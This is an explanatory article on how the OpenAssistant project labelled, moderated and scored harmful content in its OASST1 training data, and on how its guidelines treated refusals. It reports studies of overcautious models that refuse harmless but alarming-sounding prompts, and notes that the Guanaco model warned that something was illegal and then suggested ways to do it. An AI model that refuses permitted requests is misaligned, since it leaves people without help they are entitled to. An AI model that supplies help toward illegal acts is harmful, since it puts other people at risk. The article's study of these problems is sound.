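# How OpenAssistant handled toxicity, harmful content and refusals in its data

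## How volunteers labelled and removed harmful messages

OpenAssistant was a volunteer project that in 2023 collected conversations for training an open alternative to OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, founded the project, and LAION, a German non-profit that publishes open data for machine learning, organised the work. In early January, OpenAssistant planned to let volunteers start on the 15th. By 12 April, more than 13,500 people had taken part. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes the dataset they produced, OASST1, which contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages. Language models wrote 8,576 of the messages and people wrote the rest.

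The messages form *conversation trees*. Each tree starts with one prompt, written by someone acting as *prompter*. Several people reply as *assistant*, and each reply can branch again. Kilcher and colleagues counted 66,497 trees, of which only 10,968 were complete. Most of the others, 52,159, were single opening prompts still queued for replies. The file that OpenAssistant released for training has 10,364 trees, slightly fewer than the 10,968 complete ones.

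Developers use such data in stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) a language model learns to imitate the assistant replies. Next comes a reward model, which gives any reply a score r and learns from people's rankings. For a conversation x in which people preferred reply y₁ to reply y₂, training makes this quantity small:

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, so the quantity shrinks as the preferred reply's score rises further above the other's. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the fine-tuned model then writes new replies, and training makes it more likely to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. A harmful reply left in the data can therefore do damage both as an example to imitate and as a reply that people ranked above another.

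Kilcher announced the end of the project on 24 October 2023. The programmer Willison relayed the reasons in *OpenAssistant is Completed*: other teams were already using the data, and the project could no longer justify the overhead of running the infrastructure and the moderation teams. The project's second dataset, OASST2, was its last, according to *Open Assistant*, the front page of its code repository.

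### What reviewers had to answer

When a volunteer replied to somebody else's prompt, the website showed the reply to other volunteers, together with the conversation above it, and asked whether it was spam. For assistant replies, it also asked whether the reply failed at its task. The rest of the form consisted of five yes-or-no *guideline tags* and a set of five-point *rating scales*. LAION's *Guidelines* defined the safety-related labels roughly as follows.

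| Label | What the reviewer had to decide |
|---|---|
| Spam | Is this unrelated text that adds nothing to the prompt before it? If it opens a tree, is it an unlikely way to start a conversation with an assistant? |
| Not appropriate (tag) | If this is a user's prompt, does it lack a clear request? |
| Personal information (tag) | Does it give non-public details that could identify the user or a private third party? |
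| Hate speech (tag) | Does it show prejudice towards a group that the law protects in Germany, the UK, the USA or the reviewer's own country? |
| Sexual content (tag) | Does it contain sexually explicit material, or ask for it? |
| Rude to polite (scale) | How does it treat the person it addresses? Is it dismissive or insulting? |
| Violent to harmless (scale) | Does it describe explicit violent acts, or glorify, encourage or play down violence? |

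The fifth tag marked text in the wrong language, and the remaining scales covered quality, humour, creativity and helpfulness.

"Not appropriate" is the label most likely to mislead, because it sounds like a catch-all for offensive material but on a user's prompt meant only that a request was missing. It would therefore apply to a single stray word but not to a clear request for help in hurting somebody. LAION gave no definition for assistant replies, and volunteers who never looked the term up presumably used it in its everyday sense, so the label probably mixes two different complaints. Kilcher and colleagues nevertheless counted it as a toxicity label when they compared human judgements with an automatic classifier.

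The spam question was also narrow. Under LAION's wording, a hateful reply that addresses the prompt is not spam. Kilcher and colleagues describe the question more loosely, as a check for anything unsuitable for the dataset, including trolling, and it is hard to know which version reviewers had in mind. The hate-speech tag relied on the law where the reviewer lived, so two people in different countries could both follow the rule and label the same message differently.

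The human label named "toxicity" in the released files can also mislead readers, because it seems to be the rude-to-polite scale. The scales that Kilcher and colleagues list include rudeness but not toxicity, and the files have no rudeness label. Rows in a copy of OASST1 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, support this reading. After a long answer about economics, a prompter wrote "Now explain it to a dog". Reviewers rated that message 0.5 for toxicity, the midpoint of the scale, and zero for both hate speech and violence.

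LAION told reviewers to keep their own beliefs out of their judgments. Its *Classifying an assistant reply* also told them to skip a reply if they could not tell whether it was accurate, and to give lower ratings to text written by a chatbot. It allowed them to use detectors for such text but warned that these can miss chatbot writing and flag human writing.

### Three reviews and a threshold

Under the settings Kilcher and colleagues published, every message needed three reviews and an acceptance score of at least 0.6. Volunteers could also red-flag a message, and the software deleted any reply with more than four flags. When volunteers flagged an opening prompt, the software abandoned the whole conversation tree as "aborted low-grade". It also halted a tree if more than 25 people skipped replying to one of its messages.

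It filed those trees under "halted by moderator", even if no moderator had looked at them. LAION's *Get Message Tree State* lists ten tree states but has no separate state for automatic halts, so the number of halted trees is a poor measure of how often a person stepped in.

The software asked reviewers for full labelling on every opening prompt and every assistant reply, but in only one in ten reviews of a prompter's later messages. The rest asked only for the mandatory labels. This makes some sense because SFT trained the model only on the assistant's side of the conversation, so it was not trained to imitate rude prompters.

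Kilcher and colleagues do not list which labels were mandatory. In Hugging Face's rows for assistant replies, a typical message has three answers each on spam, wrong language and quality, and two on every other label. This pattern suggests a short form with those three questions, although reviewers who left optional boxes blank would also produce it. A thread in LAION's *Open-Assistant Discussions* titled "Spam shouldn't be required to click every time" is consistent with a compulsory spam question.

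On either explanation, some reviewers gave no answer about hate speech or sexual content. One reply from February 2023, a harmless explanation of how computers exchange data, stayed in the dataset with four answers on spam and none on hate speech, sexual content or personal information. Prompter replies could have lacked these answers much more often. If the short form left out the tags and the software chose the form separately for each review, there was about a 73% chance (0.9³) that none of the three reviewers saw them. But eight prompter replies in two trees from early February, in the Hugging Face copy, all carry the tags, so that rate cannot have applied throughout, and the one-in-ten rule probably came later.

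The acceptance score is another thing that has to be worked out from the data, because Kilcher and colleagues give the threshold without a formula. On 6 February 2023 a prompter asked what regulators could do about a monopsony, a market with a single buyer, when that buyer is an employer who might abuse its power over workers. One of the replies explained where to keep the code of a software mod. According to Hugging Face's record, it received three reviews:

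- One reviewer marked it as spam and two did not, which gives an average of 0.33.
- Both reviewers who answered the question about failing at the task said that it had failed.
- The message passed.

The simplest reading is that the score was the share of reviewers who did not mark the message as spam. This reply scored 1 − 0.33 = 0.67, just above the threshold of 0.6. A second spam mark would have lowered the score to 0.33, and the reply would have been rejected. On this reading, the threshold works as a majority vote when there are three reviewers. All three also judged that the reply had failed at its task, but this did not affect the score.

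If each of the three reviewers spots a bad message with probability q, independently of the others, at least two of them spot it with probability 3q² − 2q³. This is 97% for q = 0.9 and 78% for q = 0.7, so the vote works well when reviewers are attentive. At q = 0.5 it is 50%, no better than a single reviewer.

The simple reading does not fit every row. Elsewhere in the same tree, somebody answered a question about historical monopsonies with a remark about the descendants of the painter Bouguereau. Two of its four reviewers marked it as spam, yet it passed with a score that should have been 0.5. The fourth review may have arrived after the first three had decided the outcome. The threshold may also have been lower that week, since Kilcher and colleagues say that they varied the settings during collection, and the tree's opening prompt has three direct replies although the published maximum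 is two. Or the score may have included the wrong-language tag, since OpenAssistant names a wrong language as a frequent reason for deletion.

More important for safety, the hate-speech and sexual-content tags do not appear to have counted in the vote. Messages with these tags went to a moderator. A harmful but on-topic message could receive three honest "not spam" answers, and its removal then depended on a moderator or on enough red flags.

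### Moderators, points and the Trollboard

The moderators, who were also volunteers, checked messages that reviewers had tagged and reports submitted through the website or the project's Discord server. They could delete a single message or everything a user had written, at their discretion. Kilcher and colleagues don't say how many moderators there were, but they mention the moderators' limited time and a "numerical disparity" with users.

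Two measures were meant to make up for the shortage. One was a system of points, levels and leaderboards. Contributors earned more points for writing an assistant reply than for writing a prompt, but they received many of those points only later, if other people ranked the reply highly and did not mark it as spam. They could also lose points for replies that others marked as spam or voted down. This gave contributors a reason to behave if they cared about their score, which trolls presumably did not.

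Moderators could find trolls using the Trollboard, a leaderboard that only they could see. It ranked users by the negative labels, reports and down-votes on their contributions, so a moderator could start from a suspicious account and work through its messages. Kilcher and colleagues call it effective, but they give no figures on how many accounts or messages it helped to remove.

The released data still contains some bad replies, including the ones about software mods and Bouguereau, which the same anonymous account posted less than an hour apart. The account had also given a reasonable answer to the tree's opening prompt, which may have kept it low on the Trollboard, if the Trollboard existed by then. In another tree, in the Hugging Face copy, somebody in the assistant's role answered a question about machine learning by asking for a letter introducing Jeff Bezos. That reply stayed in the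 data even though fifteen people voted it down and three gave it a red flag, two short of the number needed for automatic deletion. None of these messages is harmful, but a review system should catch such obvious nonsense before anybody relies on it for subtler cases.

The project also tried to remove text copied from ChatGPT. It banned users it caught copying, deleted their contributions, and searched for telltale phrases such as "as a large language model". Kilcher and colleagues admit that some copied text will have survived. The search may also have matched volunteers' own writing, because LAION wanted replies on risky topics to warn that the assistant, being a language model, could be wrong, and a volunteer could have worded that warning much as ChatGPT would.

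### Where removed messages went

The software kept deleted messages in the database but marked them as deleted and left them out of the training export. It treated every message below a deleted one in the tree the same way, since a follow-up makes no sense without the message it answers. The target in the published settings was nine messages per tree, so deleting one early reply could remove a good part of the conversation.

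As a result, the deleted messages include abusive ones, but also ones that were dull, ungrammatical, factually wrong or in the wrong language, and some acceptable replies to a bad message. The files record whether a message was deleted but not why, so the messages that moderators removed for being harmful cannot be separated from the rest. This limits any comparison of deleted with retained messages.

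OpenAssistant also published the messages it had rejected. A separate spam file holds messages that were deleted or failed review; the export format defines spam broadly, as any message with a negative review result. The file of all trees includes aborted and halted ones. Researchers can use these files to study what a volunteer community rejected, but a developer who picks the wrong file will train a model on the rejected messages. Kilcher and colleagues recommended the completed trees for most purposes and suggested adding incomplete ones if more data was needed, although moderation of those trees had not finished.

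Even the recommended trees may contain errors. In the copy on Hugging Face, a tree marked as ready for export includes an assistant reply that is actually a question about managing stakeholders and has a negative review result. Someone outside the project made that copy and may have introduced the error.

### Who did the reviewing

Kilcher and colleagues report that a small number of heavy contributors supplied a significant proportion of the dataset, and they expect these people's values to be over-represented in it. In the monopsony tree, for example, one account wrote an assistant reply and returned five hours later as the prompter to answer it. Outsiders can't check whether the same few people also decided what to remove, because the files give only an average and a count for each label and don't record who answered. For the same reason, outsiders couldn't detect a handful of very strict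 or very lax reviewers.

The best-known figures about the volunteers are that 89.1% of the annotators identified as male and that their median age was 26. Kilcher and colleagues present these as facts about the annotators in general, but the demographics section they cite describes only one source, a survey they announced on Discord. It received 270 answers, from about 2% of contributors. The 89.1% figure doesn't quite match that total (240 of 270 is 88.9% and 241 is 89.3%), so it may come from an earlier count or leave out some answers.

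The survey sample was bound to be skewed, since the method, as Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge, favoured people who were on Discord and active at the time. Over 95% of respondents were glad to have contributed, as one would expect from a project's regulars. More than a quarter of the messages in OASST1 are in Spanish, largely because well-known figures in the Spanish-speaking machine-learning community publicised the project, and many of the people who joined that way may never have seen the survey. The 89.1% figure therefore describes only the people who answered, though the volunteers as a whole were plausibly mostly young men too.

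If the wider pool was similarly uniform, the majority vote was less reliable than the 97% and 78% above, which assume that reviewers make mistakes independently. People of similar age and background are more likely to miss the same insult, and a vote among three reviewers who share a blind spot is not much better than one reviewer's judgment.

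## What the guidelines said about refusing requests

Volunteers who wrote replies worked from a list of rules on the project's website, and the list made refusal an exception. LAION told them not to dodge a question unless it broke a guideline, and only a few guidelines gave grounds for declining. A reply could not contain:

- text that breaks the law of Germany, the UK, the USA or the volunteer's own country
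- encouragement of violence, paedophilia or the violation of somebody else's rights
- information that the user could use for self-harm, if there was a plausible suspicion that they intended to
- personal information about third parties that isn't public

LAION's guidelines called for an answer to most other requests, with a warning on risky topics such as medicine, law and chemistry. On these topics, a reply had to explain the dangers, point out that a language model can produce false information, and tell the user to consult a professional before acting.

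The rule about the law forbids only text that is itself illegal, and text about an illegal act is often legal. In many countries, for example, anyone may explain how burglars open locks. Kilcher and colleagues describe a stricter policy of discouraging and denying requests for illegal or highly inappropriate content. Volunteers worked from LAION's list, so some of them probably answered requests that the stricter policy would have ruled out.

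LAION's *Examples*, a page of sample conversations for volunteers, shows the intended tone more clearly. In one, a user wants help with fractal wood burning, a craft that uses high-voltage current to burn branching patterns into wood. The assistant explains roughly how it works without giving set-up instructions, warns that a single slip could be fatal, and suggests making the patterns with static electricity instead. In another, the assistant advises an Ethiopian user with a broken leg to see a doctor as soon as possible, then offers to help make a cast.

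In the most careful example, a user asks which European countries offer assisted suicide, and the assistant lists them. In a separate conversation, the user first asks what to do about feeling worthless, then asks the same question about assisted suicide. This time the assistant declines, explains why it is worried and offers the number of a prevention hotline. The rule depends on what the user has disclosed, so the same person could start a new conversation, not mention feeling worthless and get the list.

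### The case for informed consent

Kilcher and colleagues based their approach to refusals on *informed consent*, the principle that people may choose to take a risk once they understand it. They wanted the assistant to point out dangers, admit its own weaknesses, such as making up facts, and refuse only in the worst cases rather than decline whole categories of request.

The argument for this is that refusing whole categories of requests fails many people who have harmless reasons for asking. Somebody with a broken leg and no doctor nearby, for example, is better off with cautious advice than with none. Questions that only sound improper are also better answered than refused. heise online's *OpenAssistant* reports that ChatGPT rejected a question about rituals for summoning spirits as unethical, while OpenAssistant's model explained the rituals' cultural and religious background.

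But consent only justifies risks to the person who gives it. A warning may help someone who is about to electrocute themselves, but it doesn't protect other people from someone who asks about poisons. LAION's list banned encouraging violence, but that wording is too narrow to cover a dry description of how a poison works. Kilcher and colleagues noted that anyone running the model could add a second model to filter unsuitable input, but people who download an open model can also leave the filter out.

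OpenAI has since moved some way in the same direction. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes *safe-completion* training, which focuses on whether the reply is safe instead of making the model refuse any request that looks bad. This training made models more helpful and at least as safe across the categories of harm that OpenAI tested. On malicious prompts, the extra helpfulness came from redirecting the user to something safe, much as LAION's assistant did with static electricity. However, OpenAI used dedicated safety training, while OpenAssistant had only its volunteers' conversations.

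### Prompts that left only refusal

LAION also wanted the people writing prompts to ask questions that reflect real needs, with varied phrasing and levels of politeness. It told them not to attempt *jailbreaks*, which are prompts meant to get a model to break its rules, and not to make requests that "leave the assistant with no other choice but to refuse".

LAION gave no reason for the second rule, but it is easy to think of some. Volunteers would have had to read the requests and write replies without pay. *ClimateGPT* (2024), a paper on a climate-research model whose developers used OASST1, mentions that writing safe replies to harmful prompts can be especially stressful. A request that can only be refused also makes a poor start to a conversation tree.

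LAION had asked volunteers not to write harmful requests, so OASST1 probably has few examples of one followed by a good refusal. This is a drawback because a model learns when to refuse largely from such examples. The dataset must contain some, since volunteers broke rules and reviewers had no label for this particular breach.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had done the opposite a year earlier. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes two sets of conversations between paid workers and language models. For the helpfulness set, workers asked for assistance and chose the better of two replies at each turn. For the harmlessness set, they tried to provoke the model into using toxic language or helping with something like a bank robbery, and chose the *more* harmful reply. The first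 round produced 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. At about four comparisons per conversation, the harmlessness comparisons came from roughly 10,000 conversations.

Choosing the more harmful reply still produces usable pairs. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) explains that a reward model can learn from them to give that reply the lower score.

For Anthropic's data, Bai and colleagues let workers decide for themselves what counted as harmful. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) sorted the workers' prompts by topic and found theft, drugs, violence and racist language, but also a group of irrelevant prompts, such as a question about whether time only flows forward. Workers also chose the replies that made the conversation worse, so Bai and colleagues thought the data was probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour and advised others to let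 workers choose the better reply.

The less harmful reply in a pair also isn't always a good refusal. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) quotes an example from Anthropic's data in which the assistant, asked about the best time of day to steal from a convenience store, replied that it wasn't familiar with stealing convenience store items. So Anthropic's data had plenty of harmful requests but fewer good refusals than the numbers suggest, while OASST1 was probably short of both.

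### What the rankings could teach

The shortage affects SFT because a model cannot imitate replies missing from its training data. The effect on the reward model is easier to see with numbers in its training loss, −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)).

Suppose two volunteers answered the question about wood burning, and people preferred the reply with a warning to the one with only instructions. If the reward model gives the reply with the warning 2.0 and the other 0.5, the difference is 1.5, σ(1.5) is about 0.82, and the loss, using the natural logarithm, is about 0.2. If the scores were reversed, σ(−1.5) would be about 0.18 and the loss about 1.7. The correction to the scores during training would also be about four and a half times as large, because it is proportional to one minus σ of the difference.

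This works for the prompt x and may work for similar prompts. If the data contains no requests for help with a poisoning, no term in the loss involves such a request, and the scores for replies to it depend on what the model learned elsewhere.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two replies' scores. Adding ten points to both leaves it unchanged, so training gives the model no fixed standard of what is acceptable. If both replies to a harmful request comply with it, training raises the score of the one people preferred relative to the other.

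Bai and colleagues found that preference models, their name for reward models, did much worse than chance on harmlessness when trained mainly on helpfulness comparisons. This is presumably because the harmful reply is often the one that does what the user asked.

LAION told OpenAssistant's rankers to put factual accuracy and helpfulness first but to penalise replies without adequate warnings, though it didn't say how heavily. It told them to rank a reply that admits to not knowing the answer below correct replies and above incorrect ones, but didn't say where to rank refusals. A ranker who applied all the guidelines would put a justified refusal above a harmful answer, but one who mainly remembered to put helpfulness first might not.

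The published settings called for three rankings. When there are two replies to compare, the majority decides the winner, and the reward model is trained on that result with no record of any disagreement.

Bianchi and colleagues added between 100 and 2,000 harmful instructions with safe replies, most of them refusals, to a training set of 20,000 ordinary instructions. Adding a few hundred, or about 3% of the total, made the models substantially safer with no significant loss of ability. With 2,000, the model reacted too cautiously to more than half of a set of harmless prompts that sounded alarming, such as questions about killing weeds. If 3% were also enough for OASST1, about 310 of the 10,364 trees in its training file would have filled the gap. But Bianchi and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to write the safe replies. OpenAssistant banned text from ChatGPT, so its volunteers would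 have had to write them by hand.

### Warnings that sounded like ChatGPT

The ban may have removed some refusals from the dataset, because the search for phrases typical of ChatGPT could also match warnings that volunteers had written themselves.

LAION's rule uses the phrase "as a language model", without "large", so a literal search for "as a large language model" would have missed text from a volunteer who copied the rule's wording. But Kilcher and colleagues give the longer phrase only as an example of what they searched for, so they may have searched for the shorter one too.

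Phrases of this kind are common in refusals. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) uses "as a language model" as one of its phrases for detecting refusals automatically. It is therefore reasonable to infer that the search removed some refusals, both copied ones and ones that volunteers had written in ChatGPT's style, but nobody has shown that it did, or how many. The search probably had a small effect compared with the rules for prompts, because it could only remove a refusal if somebody had first made a request that called for one. Searching the published spam file for the same phrases would give a rough estimate of how many refusals were removed.

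### Nobody has counted the refusals

There does not seem to be a published count of refusals in OASST1. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) collected more than 8,600 refusals from public training data and sorted them by reason, but OASST1 is not among the six source datasets it lists. More than half of the refusals came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of chatbot conversations. Only 27 came from Dolly, a set of about 15,000 examples written by hand by employees of the software company Databricks, though the method was not designed to find every refusal.

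*ClimateGPT* comes closest to giving a count of refusals, noting that Dolly and OASST1 both contain "a few examples" of refusing harmful prompts. These were not enough to make the model safe, so its developers added another model's replies to about 1,000 harmful prompts. They had used only the best-rated English replies from OASST1, 3,783 conversations in all. If rankers tended to mark refusals down, this selection would have left some of them out.

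Bianchi and colleagues give a reason to think the number isn't negligible. They tested Guanaco, a model fine-tuned on part of OASST1, and concluded from how often it refused that the data must contain some safety examples. Guanaco also tended to warn that something might be illegal and then suggest ways to do it, roughly as one would expect from a model that had learned to warn more often than to decline.

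Anyone counting refusals in OASST1 would first have to define a refusal. Von Recum and colleagues include replies that decline only part of a request. By that definition, LAION's wood-burning reply is a refusal, although LAION presents it as a warning. Von Recum and colleagues also distinguish refusals because the assistant *should not* help from refusals because it *cannot*. LAION told volunteers not to supply information that the assistant has no access to, such as the current weather, so OASST1 probably contains some "cannot" refusals. A search for stock phrases would mix these with the refusals that matter for safety.

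### Explanations and flat refusals

The wording of the volunteers' refusals matters as well as their number. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split safe replies to harmful requests into a stock statement ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") and an explanation of what is wrong with the request. They fine-tuned several models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, changing only the form of the safety replies. The table below shows the share of prompts that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, answered in two tests.

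| Safety replies in training | Harmless prompts that sound harmful | Harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Statement and explanation | 39% and 41% | 2% and 2% |
| Statement only | 48% and 44% | 3% and 2% |
| Explanation only | 71% and 60% | 2% and 6% |
| Explanation that names the request | 80% and 72% | 4% and 5% |

Dropping the statement made the model much more willing to answer harmless questions, but slightly less safe on one of the two harmful sets. The explanation-only version complied with 20% of jailbreak-style prompts, compared with 21% for the version with both parts. The main experiments used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the effect may differ in much larger ones.

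These results favour LAION's practice of giving reasons, but they don't show whether an assistant should warn people and then help them. Kim and Kim's explanations don't include what the user asked for. When somebody asked how to blow up a house, the explanation-only model produced a warning that it was illegal and dangerous, but no instructions.

Much of the trouble with the stock statement seems to come from repetition. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every explanation, the model answered only 44% and 46% of the prompts in the two harmless sets, nearly as low as with the refusal. With 15 differently worded refusals, it answered 55% of each set. Thousands of volunteers writing in their own words would vary their refusals, at least when they weren't copying ChatGPT, so the search for ChatGPT's stock phrases may have improved the refusals that remained.

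## What the automated toxicity analysis found

To check the volunteers' work, Kilcher and colleagues ran messages from OASST1 through Detoxify, an open-source classifier that scores text for toxicity. They compared its scores with reviewers' labels, and compared the scores of deleted and retained messages. They concluded that people and the classifier broadly agreed and that moderation had worked. Both conclusions may be right, but the published numbers are weak evidence for them, partly because Detoxify is built to detect abuse, not dangerous advice.

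### What Detoxify measures

Detoxify takes a piece of text and returns several scores between 0 and 1. Hanu and Thewlis built it at the content-moderation company Unitary, and their documentation, *Detoxify*, describes three versions. Kilcher and colleagues don't name the one they used, but it must have been the multilingual one, since the other two were trained only on English comments. That version scores text for toxicity, severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults, identity attacks and sexually explicit content. They used all of these scores except severe toxicity.

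Hanu and Thewlis started from XLM-RoBERTa, a language model pre-trained on text in 100 languages. They trained it further on comments from Wikipedia and from Civil Comments, a commenting platform for news sites, along with translations into six other languages. Up to ten people had rated each comment. Their instructions defined a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" comment that was somewhat likely to make you leave a discussion. Detoxify therefore predicts whether a comment would put people off an online discussion, rather than whether a chatbot's reply could help somebody do harm.

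The usual measure of such a classifier is its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. On test comments, Hanu and Thewlis report an AUC of 92.7% for Spanish, 89.8% for Russian, 89.6% for French and 89.2% for Italian. These are good results, but a classifier this accurate can still raise many false alarms when toxic messages are rare. Suppose 10 messages in 1,000 are toxic, and a filter catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the rest. It will flag 8 toxic messages and 99 harmless ones.

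Kilcher and colleagues limited the analysis to English, Spanish, Russian, French and Italian, which they said made up over 83% of OASST1. By OpenAssistant's own counts, the five languages account for 129,677 of 161,443 messages, or about 80%. Kilcher and colleagues describe these as the languages that Detoxify supports, but it also supports Portuguese and Turkish, which would have added only about 3,400 messages. Detoxify does not support German, Chinese or Thai, which together have more than 13,000 messages.

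### Whether reviewers and Detoxify agreed

For the first comparison, Kilcher and colleagues correlated Detoxify's six scores with three human labels (hate speech, not appropriate and sexual content) across 115,153 messages. A correlation of 1 means two measures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. In a matrix of the results, the researchers saw a correlation "in at least one element of each row and column", which they took as a sign of agreement.

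This is a low bar. Three labels and six scores make 18 pairs, and six correlated pairs would be enough to meet it even if the other 12 showed no correlation. Kilcher and colleagues also don't say how large a correlation has to be to count. In a sample of this size, chance alone would rarely produce one above about 0.006 (2/√115,153), so a correlation can be real and still far too weak to be useful.

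It also matters which pairs are correlated. If messages that people tagged as hate speech scored high for identity attacks, and those tagged as sexual content scored high for explicitness, that would be good evidence that people and Detoxify had detected the same things. A correlation somewhere in each row and column doesn't guarantee that these particular pairs are correlated.

Two measures of something rare can have a respectable correlation and still disagree about many messages. Suppose reviewers tag 1,000 messages out of 100,000 as hate speech, Detoxify flags 1,000 as identity attacks, and 300 messages are in both groups. The correlation is about 0.29, yet Detoxify has missed 700 of the 1,000 messages that reviewers tagged.

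The "not appropriate" label is a poor test of agreement between reviewers and Detoxify. For prompts, which make up 57% of the messages in OASST1, the label meant that the message contained no request, not that it was offensive. It could still correlate with toxicity, because people who swear at the assistant usually aren't asking for anything, but that wouldn't show that reviewers and Detoxify were judging the same quality.

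The rude-to-polite scale would have been a better human label to compare with Detoxify's scores, because it is much closer to the definition that Detoxify's raters used. Kilcher and colleagues left it out of their list of toxicity labels. The two measures can differ widely on a single message: reviewers rated "Now explain it to a dog" 0.5 on the scale, but Detoxify gave it only 0.04 for toxicity. OpenAssistant published both scores, so anyone could calculate their correlation over the whole dataset.

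### Deleted and retained messages

The second comparison covered 74,781 messages, of which 3,422 had failed review or been removed by moderators. Kilcher and colleagues averaged each Detoxify score separately for the deleted and the retained messages.

| Detoxify category | Deleted (3,422) | Retained (71,359) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 4.625% | 0.988% | 4.7 |
| Obscene | 1.965% | 0.574% | 3.4 |
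| Threat | 0.411% | 0.102% | 4.0 |
| Insult | 2.085% | 0.715% | 2.9 |
| Identity attack | 0.651% | 0.121% | 5.4 |
| Sexually explicit | 1.39% | 0.177% | 7.9 |

Deleted messages scored higher in every category, most clearly for sexually explicit content. Kilcher and colleagues say this shows the moderation was effective. It does show that moderation removed messages that were more toxic than average by Detoxify's measure.

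The percentages are average scores, not shares of messages. An average of 1.965% for obscenity could mean that all 3,422 deleted messages scored about 0.02, or that 67 of them scored 1 and the rest scored 0. The second is probably closer to the truth, because ordinary messages score far below the averages. In four conversation trees from February 2023, 40 of the 46 messages have a toxicity score below 0.001, which is about a tenth of the average for retained messages. A small number of high scores must be pulling that average up.

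Because scores can't be negative, the share of messages scoring 0.5 or more can't be greater than twice the average score. For toxicity among deleted messages, that limit is 9.25%, so at least nine in ten scored below 0.5 and would have passed a filter set at that level. Many were presumably harmless messages that people had deleted for other faults. Kilcher and colleagues conclude that scores like Detoxify's are not enough to decide what to leave out of the dataset.

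The table does not show how many harmful messages the moderators missed. They could have missed most of them despite the large gap between the averages, because there were 21 times as many retained messages as deleted ones. If each toxicity score were an accurate probability that the message is toxic, we would expect about 158 toxic messages among the deleted (4.625% of 3,422) and 705 among the retained (0.988% of 71,359). Moderation would then have removed only 18% of the toxic messages.

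That figure understates how well the moderators did. Detoxify flags some harmless messages, and LAION had asked for prompts with varying degrees of politeness, so many rude messages were supposed to stay. A fair estimate would require people to read a random sample of retained messages. If they read 300 and found nothing harmful, they could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%, which would still allow for around 700 harmful messages.

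The comparison probably also leaves out some of the worst material. Kilcher and colleagues excluded trees that were incomplete at the time of export because moderation might not have finished. The sample seems to consist only of completed trees, since its 74,781 messages are 81% of all messages in completed trees, close to the five languages' share of the whole dataset. It would therefore exclude trees that the software had abandoned because of their opening prompt, and a troll's first attempt would usually end up in one of those.

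### Rude but harmless, polite but dangerous

Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?* reports that Detoxify scored "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" at 99.70% for toxicity, and the same sentence without "stupid" at 0.05%. Neither sentence insults anyone, but in Detoxify's training comments, words like "stupid" were usually aimed at somebody.

Detoxify can give high scores to text that contains no swearing. Unitary reports a score of 91.41% for the claim that women are not as smart as men, which is the sort of remark that makes people leave a discussion. But a polite, well-organised explanation of how to poison somebody would probably score low, because it would be worded like a recipe and none of the categories covers dangerous information. The threat category is for text that threatens somebody, not text that would help to carry out a threat.

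The scores may also miss context. Detoxify scores only the text it receives, and each score in OASST1 belongs to a single message, which suggests that Kilcher and colleagues passed each message to Detoxify on its own. If so, a reply such as "Yes, that dose would be enough" would get the same score after a question about a headache tablet as after a question about killing a relative. In *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026) describe supervised classifiers in general as brittle when meaning depends on context or when somebody rephrases the text. They add that sarcasm, condescension and other implicit forms of toxicity are harder to detect than slurs.

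These weaknesses matter more for assistant replies than for prompts, because models learn to imitate the replies. LAION told volunteers to keep replies polite, so a harmful reply that otherwise followed the guidelines would be polite, and Detoxify is most likely to miss harmful text of that kind.

### Errors across languages

About a third of the messages in the five languages are Spanish, and Detoxify's scores for Spanish are not directly comparable with those for English. In one of the February trees, an assistant tells a grateful user in Spanish that it is glad to have helped and would be delighted to help again. Detoxify gave this reply 0.030 for obscenity, higher than the average for deleted messages. None of the English messages in the four trees scored above 0.002.

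A score of 0.03 is too low to trigger any sensible filter, but it does affect averages as small as 0.574%. If the deleted messages included a larger share of Spanish than the retained ones, their average would rise even if they were no more obscene. Kilcher and colleagues don't break the results down by language, so it's unclear how much of the gap this explains. The difference in languages is unlikely to explain all of it, since the gap appears in every category and is large in several. Messages deleted for a wrong language tag also add some noise, because Detoxify may have scored text in languages it had no toxicity training in.

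More recent research suggests that translating the text into English and running an English classifier on it could serve as a check. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), by researchers at Meta and two universities, tested eight open-source classifiers, including Detoxify's multilingual and original English models, on 17 languages. For each language, it compared the best classifier on the original text with the best combination of a translation system and an English classifier. Translating first gave a higher AUC in 13 of 16 languages when the classifiers used on the original text had been trained on a different kind of data from the test. When a classifier had been trained on the same kind of data, translating first did better in only three of seven languages.

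OASST1 is closer to the first situation, since conversations with an assistant are unlike comments on Wikipedia or news sites. Translation also tended to help more in languages with plenty of text online, and Spanish and Russian have some of the most. Translating the Spanish and Russian messages into English and scoring them with an English classifier would therefore be a sensible way to test the published averages.

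Translation wouldn't fully solve the problem, though. Dan and colleagues warn that translation systems can add toxicity or hide it, and *Translate, then Detect* notes that many slurs and taboos have no direct equivalent in another language. Dan and colleagues also warn that classifiers used to filter multilingual data can misclassify idioms, dialect and reclaimed slurs as abuse. A stricter automatic filter on OASST1 could therefore remove more harmless messages in some languages than in others.

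### The scores published with each message

OpenAssistant's released files include a field for Detoxify's scores in all seven categories, so developers can choose their own thresholds. One of these scores and one of the human labels are both called "toxicity", so a developer who mixes them up when filtering could end up with a very different selection.

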